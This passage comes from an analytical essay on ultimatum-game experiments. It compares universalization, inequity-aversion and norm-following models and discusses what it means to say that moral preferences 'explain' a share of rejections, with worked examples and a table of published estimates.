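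Juan-Bartroli tested whether people's moral judgments follow universalization, using public goods games and other games. In one public goods game, contributions wasted money, so everyone would be poorer if everyone contributed. Universalization therefore implies that contributing is inappropriate, but participants still rated larger contributions as more appropriate. Evidently people can approve of acts that would leave everyone worse off if everyone did them, and refusing a low offer may be one such act. To explain his results, Juan-Bartroli adds a concern for other people's payoffs to the norm. That concern gives no reason to reject a low offer either, since rejection costs the proposer money.

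The universalization term also covers only the players' own earnings. In the experiment by Casal and colleagues, proposers could take 5 euros from a medical charity. A player who cared only about universalization would take all of it, because two players like her would then have 14 euros to share instead of 9. Yet many informed responders refused a 5-euro offer from proposers who had taken all the money, presumably because they thought taking it was wrong.

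### Adding a norm that requires rejection

The conclusion changes if morality can include a rule against accepting unfair offers, as it does for Kimbrough and Vostroknutov. Suppose that accepting less than half also costs the responder a fixed amount φ, her discomfort at breaking the rule. Her threshold, up to half of the sum, becomes

(αw + φ) / (1 − κ + 2α).

With w = 10, α = 0.25 and κ = 0, a φ of 1 raises the threshold from 1.67 to 2.33. The model now fits Ben, whose φ makes him refuse even though his α is zero. A positive α is still sufficient for rejecting but no longer necessary.

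Both versions are compatible with the correlations between morality and thresholds that Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe set out to explain. One of these correlations, between rule-following and thresholds, is also weaker than they suggest. Another relies on Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's moral questionnaire, which does not measure universalization. People who score higher on it might have a higher κ or a higher φ, and either would raise their thresholds. The model does show that such a correlation does not prove that anyone rejects offers on moral grounds, since a moral concern that never favours rejection can produce it.

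The two versions make different predictions about people who do not mind being behind. If moral concern only amplifies spite, it should not affect their thresholds. Researchers could measure α with choices between fixed payoffs, with no proposer to judge, and then check whether personal norms predict thresholds among people whose α is close to zero.

The impunity game already provides some evidence that moral concern does more than strengthen spite. In the model without φ, accepting an offer in this game is better than refusing it by (1 − κ + α)y, so a responder should accept any positive offer, however spiteful or moral she is. Yet many of Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's responders demanded half, and more did so after the moral instruction. Spite gives no reason to refuse in this game, so moral concern must have affected them in some other way.

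In the ultimatum game, where amplification should occur, the instruction did not raise thresholds. If it had raised κ from 0.1 to 0.5, a 40% threshold would have risen to about 44%, and the results make an average rise of that size unlikely. A smaller increase in κ would not have been detectable.

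## What it means to explain a share of rejections

Capraro asked in 2018 how much of people's refusal of low offers is explained by moral preferences. "How much" could mean at least four different quantities, and the same group of responders can have a different figure for each.

### Four quantities

One of them is a count of the people who refuse 25 dollars out of 100 but would accept if they had no moral motive and were otherwise the same. If 30 in 100 refusers would accept, the removal share is 30%. This is probably what most readers have in mind, but nobody can observe it directly, because the same responder never faces the same offer both with and without her moral motive. A researcher would need an experiment that removes the moral reason to refuse and changes nothing else, which is hard to arrange. Assuring responders that it is perfectly all right to accept a low offer might weaken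 Ben's objection, but it might also calm an angry responder who has no moral objection.

The alternative is to measure each person's moral and other motives separately, and then use a model to predict what she would do if she had no moral motive. The accuracy of that prediction depends on the accuracy of the model.

Statisticians usually use "explain" differently, to mean how much of the difference between people a measure predicts. They express this as R-squared, which runs from 0 to 1, and calculating it requires only a moral measure and a threshold from each person. But R-squared can be zero when the removal share is 100%. Suppose that all responders share Ben's principle, so that accepting less than half of 10 euros is as bad for them as losing 4 euros, and that they differ only in how much they mind getting less than the other player, with an α between 0 and 0.3. Their thresholds then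 lie between 4 and about 4.4 euros, so they all refuse 3 euros. Without the principle, their thresholds would lie between 0 and about 1.9 euros, and they would all accept. The principle is responsible for every refusal of 3 euros, but it predicts none of the variation in thresholds because everyone has it.

An experimenter can instead vary how strongly moral considerations bear on the choice, randomly assign people to the versions, and compare how often they reject. The difference in rejection rates is the treatment effect of that particular change. It may be quite different from how much morality contributed to rejections before the change.

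The comparison also shows only the net effect of the wording. In the three experiments by Eriksson and colleagues, about 38% of people rejected an offer and about 21% paid to reduce the other player's payoff, so the wording must change the choices of at least 17 people in 100. But the data would look the same if 38 in 100 would reject the offer but not pay to reduce the payoff, and another 21 would pay to reduce it but not reject.

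The last quantity is the weight on morality in an estimated utility function, such as κ in the model of Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe. To estimate it, a researcher needs many choices from each person, in games where morality and other motives favour different options. The effect of κ on rejections depends on α, so a κ of 0.5 does not mean that morality explains half of them. If α is zero, a responder with a κ of 0.5 rejects nothing. If α is positive, she values every euro equally and she would accept her own offer, the threshold formula implies that setting κ to zero lowers her threshold by a fraction κ/(1 + 2α), which is one third when α is 0.25 and κ is 0.5.

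### When a rejection needs two motives

That responder also shows why shares need not add up to 100%. Her threshold is 2.50 euros out of 10, so she refuses an offer of 2. Accepting it is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = −0.5 to her. Without the moral motive, accepting is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so she accepts. Without the dislike of being behind, it is worth 1, so she also accepts. Removing either motive eliminates the rejection, so each has a removal share of 100% and the two shares add up to 200%.

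If the proposer offers her 1 euro instead, she refuses with or without the moral motive, because her α alone gives her a threshold of 1.67 euros. Her dislike of being behind now explains the whole rejection. The removal share for a population therefore depends on which offers proposers make.

The shares can also add up to zero. Suppose that Anna, who minds each euro of the gap as much as losing 60 cents, also adopts Ben's principle. If she is offered 2 euros out of 10, either motive alone would make her refuse. Removing just one of them would not change her decision, so both removal shares are zero.

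A real population probably contains people of all these kinds. Imagine 100 people who reject a certain offer. Ten of them need both motives, 50 would reject for either one alone, 25 have only a social reason and 15 have only a moral one. Without moral motives, 25 of them would accept, and without social preferences, 35 would, so the two removal shares add up to 60%. But moral motives alone would be enough to make 65 of them reject. It is therefore true both that morality explains a quarter of these rejections and that it could produce about two thirds of them.

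The private impunity game gives evidence about the 65 but not the 25. People who refuse in that game must have a reason that is enough to make them refuse even when doing so doesn't hurt the proposer, but some of them would still refuse an ultimatum offer without that reason.

One way to make the shares add up to 100% is to add the motives one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each contributes. For the responder who needs both motives, whichever is added last produces the rejection, so each gets 50%. For Anna with her new principle, either motive is enough, so whichever is added first produces the rejection and each again gets 50%. The method therefore doesn't distinguish a person who would accept without her moral motive from one who would reject anyway, which is the difference the removal share is meant to capture.

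Even "without the moral motive" is ambiguous. In the model, raising κ puts more weight on the universalization term and less on the responder's own money, and the calculation above undid both changes. If we remove only the universalization term and leave her own money at half its weight, accepting 2 euros is still worth −0.5 and she still refuses. So the moral motive explains the whole rejection if we count the smaller weight on her own money as part of that motive, and none of it if we don't.

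### What the published numbers measure

The published results run from 0.1% to 45% when converted into percentages, but they are percentages of different things.

| Source | Result | What it measures | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimbrough and Vostroknutov | Rank correlation of 0.032 between waiting at red lights and thresholds | Predicted variation | 0.032² ≈ 0.001, or 0.1% of the variation in ranks |
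| Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara | Thresholds 0.20 cents higher per point on the moral questionnaire (p = 0.018) | Predicted variation | About 0.7% of the variation in thresholds |
| Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara | R-squared of 0.001 for the moral instruction in the ultimatum game | Treatment effect, expressed as predicted variation | Average threshold 2% lower with the instruction |
| Eriksson and colleagues | 38% reject, 21% reduce | Treatment effect | 45% fewer people give up the money |
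| Eriksson and colleagues | About 6 of 80 rejecters chose "morally right" as their reason | Stated main reason, which is none of the four | 8%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 15% |
| Van Leeuwen and Alger | κ = 0.10, α = 0.16 | Moral weight | Threshold 8% lower if κ were zero |

The correlation for rule-following reflects differences between responders, so it cannot be used as a removal share. If most people care enough about norms to refuse a low offer, those who care even more will not refuse it more often. The questionnaire has the same limitation.

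R-squared is a particularly misleading way to report the effect of an instruction. In the impunity game, the moral instruction raised the share of responders who demanded half from 37% to 56%, but it explains only about 5% of the variation in thresholds. People differ so much for other reasons that a reminder can change the choices of one person in five and still leave most of the variation unexplained. The R-squared of 0.001 in the ultimatum game does reflect a small effect, but the experiment only added a moral reminder and removed nothing, so the result is equally consistent with a removal share of zero and of 100%.

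The 45% drop comes closest to measuring how many rejections depend on something moral. It can be too high because it includes people who reject out of a dislike of inequality but have moral qualms about the word "reduce". It can also be too low because it leaves out people who think unfair proposers deserve to lose their money and would reject under either wording.

The 8% who said that rejecting was morally right were not asked what they would have done without that reason, so 8% is not a direct measure of the share of rejections that moral preferences explain. The responder who needs both motives to reject would have to name only one of them, although she would have accepted the offer if either had been missing.

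Estimated weights look more promising because a model can predict what happens when one motive disappears. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe report that the average predicted threshold falls from about 3% of the sum to 1% when they leave out universalization, which suggests that morality accounts for two thirds of it. But they estimated α and β again without κ and got different values, so the comparison shows how much κ matters to the model's fit. To isolate the effect of the moral motive, we should keep α the same and set κ to zero. For the average person in their sample (α = 0.14, κ = 0.22), the predicted threshold then falls from 1.4% to about 1.1%, or by about a quarter. All of these thresholds are so far below those of real responders that we can't apply either fraction to actual rejections with any confidence.

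### Sorting people into types

Some economists divide people among motives instead of dividing each rejection among them. They use finite mixture models, which assume that the population consists of a few types, each with its own preferences. Bland's *Mixture models* describes the result as the fraction of the data that each of the researcher's candidate models generated.

The researcher first chooses the number of types. A computer then searches for the preferences and population shares that make the observed choices most likely. Finally, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular person belongs to each type. If 60% of people are type A and 40% are type B, and a person's choices are four times as likely for type B as for type A, the probability that she is type B is 1.6/2.2, or 73%.

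The shares of the types add up to 100% because the model assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one type. Whether the shares show how much a motive explains depends on which types the model includes. If it includes only purely inequity-averse and purely moral people, it will assign a responder whose choices reflect both motives to the type that fits them better, and attribute all her rejections to that type's motive.

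Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, estimated such a model for 160 students in Zurich. Each made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with another person, and repeated them three months later. In 39 choices the other person had done nothing beforehand, and in the other 78 he had treated the student kindly or unkindly. The researchers did not decide in advance what the types would be like, and they chose three because that number sorted people most clearly.

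About half of the students were moderate altruists, who would pay 15 cents to give the other person a dollar when they were ahead and 7 cents when they were behind. Another 35% to 40% were strong altruists, who would pay 86 cents and 19 cents in the same two situations. The remaining 10% or so were averse to being behind and would pay to lower the income of someone who had more. None of the types was purely selfish. Three months later, 76% of the students fell into the same type as before.

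The study did not include an ultimatum game, but its types can be used to predict behavior in one. Both kinds of altruist value the other person's money even when they are behind, and their wish to repay unkindness is too weak to outweigh this, so they should accept every offer. Apart from random errors, only the 10% who are averse to being behind should reject. In the experiments by Eriksson and colleagues, about four times that share refused a quarter of the sum. Anger could explain the remaining rejections as well as morality could, and the Swiss students may differ from the Americans in other ways. The study has no moral type, so a student who gives money away because she thinks it is right counts as an altruist.

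Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, studied responders using a representative Dutch panel. Their model gives each person her own α and β, drawn from a continuous distribution, instead of sorting people into types. The 335 responders said whether they would accept each of eight possible offers out of 10 euros, from nothing to the whole sum, with the equal split left out.

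Just over half of these responders (53%) accepted every offer above some amount. Another 43% accepted offers in the middle and refused both very low and very high ones. Only about 55% would have accepted an offer of all 10 euros. A single threshold therefore doesn't fully describe how many people in a general population respond, although this matters little in practice because proposers hardly ever offer much more than half.

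In the model, a responder who refuses 8.50 euros when the other player would keep 1.50 must have a very strong dislike of being ahead. She might instead think it wrong to take more than her share. Bellemare and colleagues cite video experiments in which Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang found moral concerns, such as a fear of losing face, behind refusals of this kind. Bellemare and colleagues' own model has no moral term, so its estimates of α and β include the effect of any such concern. They make the same point about a wish not to waste money, which their experiment could not separate from inequity aversion.

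Two mixture models do include morality. In the one that Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated, every type has some moral concern in the sense of universalization, and the types differ in whether they also dislike being ahead, being behind or both. The model therefore doesn't identify a moral share of the population. The accepters whom Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe found in the same data come closest to a purely moral type, but they never reject offers, and they appear only when the model has three types. One statistical criterion favoured three types and another favoured two. With two types, the larger group, 61% of the sample, combines universalization with a slight dislike of inequality.

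A type that follows norms would be closer to Ben. Carpenter and Robbett (2024), in *Measuring socially appropriate social preferences*, designed an experiment to distinguish people who care about outcomes from people who want to follow social norms. In an earlier working paper, they first found mostly altruistic types, as previous studies had. When they accounted for how appropriate people considered each choice, strong altruists and norm followers described the participants better. Part of what looks like a social preference in a model without norms may therefore be a wish to do what others approve of.

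Nobody seems to have looked for such a type among responders. Ultimatum offers alone would not reveal it, because Anna and Ben refuse many of the same offers, so a mixture model could easily put them in one type. A researcher would also need choices on which they differ, such as the private impunity game, where Anna takes the money and Ben does not.
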